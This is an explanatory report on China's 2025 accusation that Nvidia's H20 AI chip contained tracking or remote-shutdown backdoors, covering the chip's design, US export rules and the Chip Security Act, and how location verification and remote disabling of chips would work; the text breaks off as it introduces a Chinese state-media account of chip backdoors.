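# China's 2025 accusations of tracking and backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip

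## The H20 chip and the export rules around it

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an artificial-intelligence chip it developed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors, Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

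The dispute matters beyond the H20. Some American legislators want exported AI chips to include functions that help enforce the export rules, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require them. These functions are of little use if foreign customers refuse to buy chips that have them. The H20 was also an odd subject for the dispute, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened it to comply with American rules, and the US government had blocked its export in April and allowed it again in July.

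### What the chip does

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the main arithmetic in neural networks, which is multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor works through a few varied tasks in quick succession, whereas an accelerator does thousands of near-identical multiplications at once. Its logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, contains many separate cores. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die store the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). The cores can't multiply a weight until the chip has fetched it from memory, so an accelerator's speed can be limited either by how fast the cores calculate or by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches them.

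The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a modified H100. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as a degraded H200 and says it was the best chip American firms could sell to China before President Trump approved the H200. The two descriptions are compatible, because the H100 and H200 use the same logic die and differ in their memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

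In the table below, the H20 and H200 processing and memory figures come from *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a market bulletin from the bank MUFG. The H100 figures and the H200's link speed come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, which compiles vendors' data sheets. The H20's link speed comes from *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, an article on the hardware news site Wccftech.

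| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| 16-bit operations per second | about 150 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link to neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

American regulators use a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The H20's score is 2,400, which divided by 16 gives about 150 trillion operations per second, less than a sixth of the H100's speed.

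Nvidia reduced the H20's speed partly by switching off cores. A benchmark entry that Wccftech examined showed 78 active core blocks on the H20, against 132 on the fastest H100. That 41% cut explains only part of the roughly 85% loss of speed, so each block must also do arithmetic at about a quarter of the H100's rate. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and the link between chips runs at full speed.

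That mixture hurts training far more than inference, the everyday running of a finished model. In training, a model processes large batches of text together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches in a very large number of operations. In inference, a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's weights again for each token. IFP therefore treats processing speed as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck in inference.

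If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20, which reads 4 terabytes a second, can read them about 57 times a second. That limits it to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so its limit is about 48. By this rough calculation, the H20 is 19% faster, despite being the weaker chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published a similar figure shortly before mass production began. It said one of Nvidia's new chips for China, evidently the H20, would run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

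The H20 loses this advantage under heavy use, though. With 16-bit weights, each byte the chip reads requires about one operation per user. In the time it takes to fetch a byte, the H20 can perform roughly 37 operations and the H100 roughly 295. Computing speed therefore starts to limit the H20 at around forty simultaneous users, and the H100 at about three hundred. These estimates are simplified, since in real systems the chip must also fetch each user's conversation from memory. The H20 was a poor chip for training models but a good one for serving them, within a limit on how many requests an operator could run on each chip at once.

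### The American rules, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, announced the first broad controls on AI chips. They aimed to keep China from obtaining high-end chips with potential military uses and from building supercomputers. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls them the most expansive export-control action in decades. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, but they applied only to chips that combined fast processing with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia had cut the link speed on these chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

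BIS concluded that the original controls still gave China chips that could train models almost as well as the leading ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the test, dropping link speed and setting new thresholds for total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly total processing performance per square millimetre of die. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800. In November, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis judged to be exactly at the new limits.

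The H20's unusual design follows from the 2023 export thresholds, which limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth or the link between chips. Nvidia therefore reduced the chip's arithmetic performance and kept or improved the other two.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed for investors, records that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. The Commerce Department also applied the restriction to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters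 in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell its stock elsewhere. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April, for surplus inventory and supplies it had already committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. These figures put Chinese demand for the H20 at about $7 to $8 billion a quarter, when Nvidia's total quarterly revenue was $44.1 billion.

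In mid-July the Trump administration reversed itself and allowed sales to resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the change while in Beijing, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down the concession, saying China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" chip. Supporters of looser controls argued that sales would keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers. Members of Congress from both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the ban had been right. A group of Democratic senators argued in a letter that chips like the H20 give China capabilities that its own chips cannot, as Tang reported. They sent the letter three days before the CAC summoned Nvidia.

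Getting permission to sell the H20 and getting a licence were separate steps. Fortune (2025) reported that the government began issuing licences in July, whereas Nvidia's annual report gives August.

In August the administration also said that Nvidia and AMD could sell the chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. Its legal basis was weak. The Congressional Research Service pointed to a constitutional clause forbidding taxes on exports and a statute barring BIS from charging fees for export licences. At the end of August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government had voiced an "expectation" of the 15% but had published no regulation, and the company warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to litigation, according to Fortune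 (2025).

### Backdoors and the terms around them

In the statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC named "vulnerabilities and backdoors" as the danger, then discussed tracking, location and remote shutdown. These are different things, and much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security without the owner's consent. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, usually one the programmer did not intend. Either can give an intruder access, and an outsider who finds the weakness may be unable to tell which kind it is, because a maker can disguise a backdoor as a mistake.

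A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely, and it need not be secret. For example, some car lenders fit a device that stops the engine from starting when the borrower misses payments. If the loan contract discloses this, the device is a kill switch but not a backdoor.

Remote-management features give a device's owner similar powers. A company's IT department can use one to wipe an employee's lost laptop, and data centres depend on them to update software and restart machines without sending a technician. The technical action may be the same as a kill switch's, and the difference is who holds the credentials. Someone who steals the IT department's password could disable every laptop in the company.

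In AI governance, a hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that helps verify or enforce rules about where or how the chip is used. A function that only reports which country the chip is in resembles a lorry's tachograph, which records the driver's hours for inspectors to check. A function that shuts the chip down outside its licensed country is a kill switch, and resembles a lorry's speed limiter, which holds the engine back. Drivers know about both devices, and the law can require both.

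Whether a hardware-enabled mechanism is also a backdoor therefore depends on disclosure and consent, which inspecting the circuit alone cannot establish. A location check is a backdoor if the maker conceals it and it bypasses the chip's normal security, but not if the maker documents it and the buyer accepts it in the contract.

### Dates from May 2025

- May 2025: Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduce the Chip Security Act in the US House.
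- Mid-July 2025: The Trump administration lifts its block on H20 sales to China.
- 31 July 2025: The CAC summons Nvidia over the H20.
- August 2025: The Trump administration announces the 15% revenue share.
- 12 August 2025: Beijing has urged firms to avoid the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).
- 15 September 2025: China's market regulator announces that Nvidia has violated the country's antimonopoly law.
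- September 2025: The CAC in effect blacklists the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China, by the Congressional Research Service's account.
- 8 December 2025: The US government approves the H200 for sale to China, on MUFG's dating.
- February 2026: Washington starts licensing small amounts of H200s for specific Chinese customers, as Nvidia (2026) disclosed.
- 21 May 2026: Beijing has yet to approve H200 imports formally, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

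## The American tracking proposals the regulator cited

The CAC's statement gave no test results and named no sources. It relied on claims that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

English versions of the second claim differ. Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* quotes the experts as saying that the technologies "have matured", and Geopolitechs' translation of the statement has the same meaning. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a news report that made the stronger claim that the chips already "have location tracking". These are different accusations, because a company can have a mature technology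 without putting it in a particular product. The milder wording is probably closer to the Chinese.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

The claim about lawmakers is easy to confirm. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on the day of the summons, named Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who had introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill in the House a week later. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was one of his co-leads. Reuters's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) counted eight House sponsors from both parties.

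The Senate text of the U.S. *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that all covered chips have location verification before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure, but Commerce could require only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law.

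The sponsors were blunter in their summary, writing in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025) that high-end AI chips "must have the ability to identify their location" before export. Anyone who read only the press release would reasonably conclude that the sponsors wanted a tracking function inside the chip.

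Companies with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the licence application, that a different user had it, or that someone had tried to tamper with it. Commerce could check the location and ownership of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one was and who was using it. Chinese buyers might dislike that record as much as the location check, since it would put their names and addresses in an American government file.

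The provision closest to the CAC's "remote shutdown" would require Commerce to study, within a year of enactment, what further mechanisms chips should have. The study would include ways to verify what work a chip is doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include a kill switch. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study. A disabling function could therefore have become mandatory about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress.

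This was only a possibility, and the bill also told Commerce to examine whether each mechanism would slow the chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, explains that the longer timetable allowed for the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips. So the sponsors seem to have had future designs in mind for the additional mechanisms, rather than something they believed Nvidia had already put in the H20.

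The possibility of a kill switch worried people in Washington before the CAC raised it. The U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July, said that nothing in the Act would direct Commerce to require hardware-based location checks or a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing confines a device to a set area.) This clause was weaker than a ban, because it did not forbid Commerce to require either. The draft also extended the 180-day deadline to a year. It was only a draft, but some of its ideas are relevant to the versions that Congress considered in 2026.

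American critics also objected to the location check. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the check would give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power. The CAC raised a similar concern about vulnerabilities, but the Center was describing what the bill would do to chips if Congress passed it.

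### Whether the bill covered the H20

The bill as introduced probably did not cover the H20, even when Nvidia exported it under a licence.

The bill identified chips by their export control classification numbers, which are codes in the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The main one, 3A090, covers high-performance AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The other two, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, cover products from neighbouring categories that reach the same performance. BIS set up this arrangement in its October 2023 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

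Tom's Hardware explains that the H20 stayed within the performance limits in 3A090 and so fell outside that classification. IFP's *The H20 Problem* links the April 2025 licence requirement to an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that a particular export needs a licence. BIS could impose the requirement this way without moving the chip into 3A090. The H20 could therefore need a US licence for export to China without being a "covered" product under the bill.

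The H20 could still have come under the bill. The bill also covered any classification number that succeeded the listed ones or was "substantially similar" to them, and Commerce might have read that phrase broadly enough to include the chip. BIS could also have rewritten 3A090 to include it. IFP wanted a new rule for chips that are good at inference, which would have been a step toward such a change.

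Even if the bill had covered the H20, a check that reports only the country would have revealed very little about a chip that Nvidia had permission to sell in China. It also wouldn't have addressed Washington's worry about supercomputers, since it couldn't distinguish a chip in a Chinese supercomputer from one in a Chinese commercial data centre. Location verification is much more useful for chips like the H100, which were not supposed to be in China at all.

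Even if the bill had become law on the day of the summons, its 180-day deadline would have fallen on 27 January 2026. The bill could not have imposed any requirement on the H20s that Chinese firms already owned in July 2025.

### The likely source of the "experts" claim

On 5 May 2025, ten days before the House bill appeared, Reuters published *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said Google already tracked the AI chips in its data centres for security.

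This article is probably the source of the CAC's claim about "US AI experts", although the CAC has not identified them. The best evidence is that the CGTN report placed Foster's remark directly after the CAC's sentence about experts, though CGTN's editors may also have been guessing at the source. The article also discusses tracking and disabling, the two functions the CAC named. Foster could be considered an expert, since he called himself "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist" in the sponsors' press release. Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, also linked the summons to Foster's May proposal in *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025).

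If the inference is right, the CAC represented Reuters's reporting fairly on tracking but poorly on shutdown. Reuters reported that the technology for verifying a chip's location existed but was not in broad use. The method it described times a signal between the chip and a secure server. Tim Fist, a former engineer at IFP, said this would give a general, country-level location. Calling the technology "mature" is defensible, although it falls far short of following a chip's movements.

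Foster also wanted regulators to write rules that would stop a chip from booting up if it was not properly licensed, which Reuters described as technologically more complex than checking location. He said that he could now have more detailed discussions with chip makers about how they would "actually implement this", which suggests that the technology was not yet mature. A start-up lock also differs from remote shutdown, in which someone sends a command to a chip that is already running. The bill that Foster later co-led did not require even the start-up lock.

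The claim that much of the tracking technology was "already built in" is also somewhat ambiguous. Reuters did not list the functions Foster had in mind, and it referred to Nvidia's chips in general without mentioning the H20. A location check can reuse parts that a chip has for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says ping-based location verification relies on security features that advanced chips already have, and that Nvidia agrees it can implement a software version. On this account, the chip already has the necessary features, but somebody still has to write the software, run the servers and get the chip's operator to connect to them.

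Foster was also promoting a bill, so he had a reason to present the technology as ready. But Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government relations strategist who focuses on AI, told Asia Times that real-time tracking of chips was "simply not feasible at scale". Real-time tracking is more demanding than an occasional country check, so Hoefer and Foster may both be right. According to Asia Times, Nvidia's chief executive had said in May that finding chips after their sale was impossible. A Chinese regulator could therefore read that Nvidia could not track its chips and that an American legislator with a physics doctorate thought most of the technology was already inside them, so it was not unreasonable to ask Nvidia to explain the discrepancy.

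### The AI Action Plan

The American proposals gained official backing on 23 July, eight days before the summons, when the Trump administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations for federal agencies. To enforce export controls, the plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". The Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council were to lead this work with industry.

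The word "existing" helps the CAC's case more than anything in the Chip Security Act, because it implies that the White House believed some AI hardware already had features that could verify its location. But the passage does not name a company, chip or feature, and "explore" does not commit anyone to using one. It also does not mention disabling chips. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that the administration had yet to work out how the technology would operate or what it would cost. Foster said he was encouraged.

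In the same plan, the White House also told a Commerce Department centre to look for possible backdoors in AI systems from adversary countries.

On 5 August, after the summons, a senior US official told Bloomberg that the government was discussing the types of "software or physical changes" that could improve tracking (*US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). If that account was accurate, officials were still looking for a tracking function they considered good enough.

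### Trackers hidden in shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had been secretly tracking some AI chips. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which carried the story, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice. They said that investigators had hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert to China. According to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025), some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The purpose was to build cases against smugglers, and American law enforcement has used such devices for decades, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025).

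The CAC could not have relied on this report, which came out on 13 August. The report describes a separate device that investigators added to a particular box after the manufacturer had finished with the product, not a function of any chip. A buyer who found the device could throw it away and keep using the server. The tracker could show where the shipment went, but nothing in the report suggests that it could read data from the chips or shut them down.

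However, the trackers were placed without the recipients' knowledge. That makes them a worse precedent for trust than the Chip Security Act, which would have imposed its requirements openly. A Chinese data-centre operator who reads that American agents have hidden devices inside servers has some reason to inspect the next delivery, whatever Nvidia promises about its chips.

The authorities' use of these trackers is only weak evidence that Nvidia's chips could not already report their own location. A chip in a crate has no power and can't respond to a server, so investigators who wanted to follow a shipment in transit would have needed a separate device either way.

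### From a proposal to a claim about the H20

The CAC cited what Americans had proposed, and what some of them thought feasible, but then alleged "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in a specific product, the H20. None of its identifiable sources supports that allegation. Some Chinese commentators offered speculation instead. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" tracking functions even though Congress had not passed the bill. He reasoned that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data, which make a backdoor technically possible. The same is true of many modern processors, including ones with no connection to the United States, so his argument gives no particular reason to suspect the H20.

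If anything, the American debate suggests that no such function was in official use. Fist told Reuters that BIS "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first, and that even a country-level location check would give the bureau far more information than it had. The legislators wanted a legal requirement because they thought the government lacked this information. This doesn't rule out a backdoor known only to an intelligence agency, since neither Congress nor BIS would necessarily know of it. Evidence about such a backdoor would have to come from the chip and its software.

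The CAC had a stronger case about future tracking. Commerce could have met the bill's requirement with software, and the official who spoke to Bloomberg also mentioned software changes. A company that bought an H20 without a tracking function in August 2025 might therefore have one added by a later update, and could not rule this out by inspecting the chip on delivery.

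## What tracking or disabling an AI chip from afar would require

The CAC alleged two functions, tracking and remote shutdown, and an engineer could build either without the other. To track a chip, someone needs a trustworthy signal from it over a network. To shut it down, they need firmware or circuitry that will stop it from working.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

GPS is a poor way to check where a data-centre chip is, because attackers can fake its signals and the building's walls often block them. Some experts therefore prefer ping-based location verification, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a procedure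 that works roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark server.
2. The server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance and store it closer to the server. The signature shows which chip the reply came from.

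The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ c × (RTT − p) / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), RTT is the round-trip time, and p is the time the chip spends processing the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds and the processing time, p, is ignored, the chip can be at most 300 × 2 / 2 = 300 km away. Subtracting a known signing time of half a millisecond lowers the limit to 225 km. But overestimating the signing time makes the limit too small and could wrongly rule out the chip's real location. Setting p to zero avoids that risk but gives a larger circle.

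Signals on the internet are slower than this. Scott Best, an engineer at the chip company Rambus, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that they travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. That is about 200 km per millisecond, the usual figure for optical fibre.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a chip and the seller wants to know whether it has ended up in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to make the 5,200 km round trip over fibre, even if the cable runs straight and the chip signs instantly. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a reply after 40 milliseconds doesn't show that the chip is there, since it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

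The 26-millisecond figure assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. A radio signal travels through air at nearly the speed of light, so the minimum time for the same trip is about 17 milliseconds.

| Round-trip time | Farthest possible distance at the speed of light | Farthest possible distance over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |
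| 133 ms | about 20,000 km | about 13,300 km |

No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so by the speed-of-light limit, a reply that takes longer than 133 milliseconds could have come from a chip anywhere on Earth.

A single server can also leave several countries as possible locations. A 300 km circle around Singapore includes southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra. With several servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this idea to rented cloud computers, whose customers can't simply trust the provider's word about where a machine is. For each possible location, the method calculates how far that location falls outside any of the circles. The paper calls the result an "alibi", and the method can rule places out but doesn't pinpoint the machine.

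Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers that this kind of check would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is".

### Why delay makes a chip seem farther away

Most network problems delay the reply. Cables take indirect routes, busy equipment holds messages in a queue, and some networks give pings low priority. An operator could also delay the reply on purpose. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. The signal can't travel faster than light, so delay can't make the chip seem closer than the strict limit allows.

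A slow reply is therefore ambiguous. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements can't rule it out. Operators would then gain nothing by stalling, but honest operators with poor connections would also come under suspicion. They list false alarms among the unsolved problems.

The speed-of-light limit often leaves a very large circle of possible locations, so some methods try to estimate the actual distance. This is harder because, as *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) explains, internet delays are not directly proportional to distance. Researchers use measurements of ordinary internet routes to convert delay into a likely distance. If a chip's connection is faster than the routes they measured, the estimate will place the chip too close to the server. The claim that a chip can seem farther away but not nearer therefore holds for the speed-of-light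 limit but not for these estimates.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept that determined smugglers could evade the checks. They recommend a central register of where each chip should be and a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. They treat timing as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

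### Keys, connections and cooperation

The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If someone copied the key, a valid signature would no longer show which device had replied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue and says on-chip location checks would probably require better protection against tampering. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute is more optimistic about Nvidia's chips. He told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, where removing it would require highly specialised tools.

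These two views are compatible, since a smuggling ring may be unable to extract a key that a government laboratory could. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

The landmark server must also be trustworthy, because the measurements are useless if an attacker controls it or its clock. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements. Some of the protocols they review still work when a certain share of the servers are compromised.

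The chip also has to be running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The check also wouldn't work at all in an air-gapped data centre, which has no connection to outside networks. Air-gapping is a common security practice, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to reconcile it with location checks.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask exporters or chip users to start the check. The data centre's operator would then know about the check and let it through the firewall. If the operator refused, BIS would know and could investigate, but it would not learn where the chip is.

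Secret tracking would be harder. A data-centre chip normally reaches the internet through its server, so any hidden report of its location would have to pass through the chip owner's equipment. The owner's staff might be unable to read an encrypted message, but they could notice a server repeatedly contacting an unfamiliar address. A log of such contacts would have been useful evidence against the H20, but the CAC did not publish one.

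The cooperative version looks affordable. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network figure comes from an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. But the post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* warns that placing a trusted server close enough to every sensitive chip might be prohibitive. Whether it is depends on how precisely the chips must be located, because detecting a move from Malaysia to Shenzhen takes far fewer servers than detecting one across a nearby border.

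Researchers have also demonstrated a basic version of this tracking on Nvidia's H100, using rented Google servers. The H20 is a modified H100, so a similar program would probably work on it. This supports the claim that the tracking technology was fairly mature, but not the claim that H20s were reporting their locations in July 2025. Nvidia later confirmed that it was developing software on the same principle, which would reportedly be available first on its newer Blackwell chips.

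### What remote shutdown would need

Disabling a chip from afar requires a trigger, a path for the trigger to reach the chip, and firmware or circuitry that acts on it. IAPS treated remote disabling as a separate project from tracking. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes remote lockdown as something regulators might do in the future if other on-chip mechanisms became available.

The most obvious trigger is a command sent over the internet. It would have to get through the data centre's firewall, reach the right server and pass through the software that controls the chip. The chip would also have to verify who sent the command, or any attacker who discovered it could switch off other people's chips. A data centre isolated from the internet would block the command.

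Isolation would not stop a trigger that is already inside the chip. For example, firmware could contain a timer that stops the chip on a set date with no outside contact. Staff at isolated sites also install software updates, so an update could add a timer even if the chip arrived without one.

Another design, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, requires a chip to have a licence, a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password. Each licence allows a certain amount of computing, measured by a meter on the chip. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. Petrie has proposed metering clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with.

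A chip that needs regular licence renewals would stop working when no new licence arrived, even if its owner had disconnected it from the internet. But a licence scheme would be very hard to hide, because Chinese companies would have noticed if their H20s needed regular renewals.

Parts of this technology already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock functions in processors its customers own, and many computers check firmware signatures at start-up. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on hardware licensing for AI as "currently nascent".

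However, many AI servers can already be switched off remotely through their baseboard management controllers. These small, separate processors handle remote management, including switching the power on and off, even when the main operating system isn't working. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 36,872 of these controllers reachable from the internet. Nearly 25,000 exposed material derived from passwords before anyone had logged in.

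Someone could exploit poor security in a server's remote-management controller to cut the power to every AI chip in the server, even if the chips had no secret function. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping the controller on a private network, but that would not stop a timer hidden in a chip.

### The security features of Hopper chips

Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips have security features that a location check or a shutdown function could use. These features are mainly meant to let customers run sensitive work on computers that someone else operates.

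Each chip contains a private key that lets it prove to an outside party that it is a particular genuine Nvidia product. The key contains no information about the chip's location and transmits nothing by itself. To verify the chip's identity, someone has to send a challenge, and software has to pass it to the chip and return the reply.

Hopper chips also check for Nvidia's digital signature before they run firmware. This protects the owner from intruders who try to install altered firmware without a valid signature, but it also prevents the owner from replacing Nvidia's firmware with their own. Nvidia, or anyone who stole its signing keys, could add a location check or a start-up condition in a signed update. A government might be able to order Nvidia to do it. An owner who refused the update would go without its security fixes.

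Attestation checks both a chip's identity and its firmware. The chip produces a signed report that includes short codes calculated from the firmware it is running, and any change to the firmware would change the codes. The owner compares them with reference values from Nvidia. A match is good evidence that nobody has altered the firmware since Nvidia released it. However, the codes would still match if Nvidia had put a hidden function in the official version. Attestation therefore helps protect against hackers and dishonest cloud providers, but does little for a buyer who distrusts Nvidia itself.

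Finally, the H100 can run work in a trusted execution environment, an area that shields code and data from the rest of the server. O'Gara and colleagues note that the chip has dedicated circuits to encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. A hospital could use this to process patient records on a rented machine without letting the cloud company read them. The encryption doesn't send the records to Nvidia, but it makes the chip's activity harder for an outsider to inspect. The columnist Wang Xinxi may have meant this feature when he pointed to private areas of encrypted data in Nvidia's chips.

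*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the H100's trusted execution environment "could implement location attestation". The H20 probably has most of the same features, given its design. These features make a location check much easier to add, which is roughly what Foster claimed in May 2025, but none of them is a location check or shuts down a working chip on command.

### Yuyuan Tantian's account of a backdoor

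On 10 August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published the most detailed public case against the H20, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips*. The account described several ways to build a backdoor, using the H20 as its example, and told readers that as consumers they could choose not to buy the chip.

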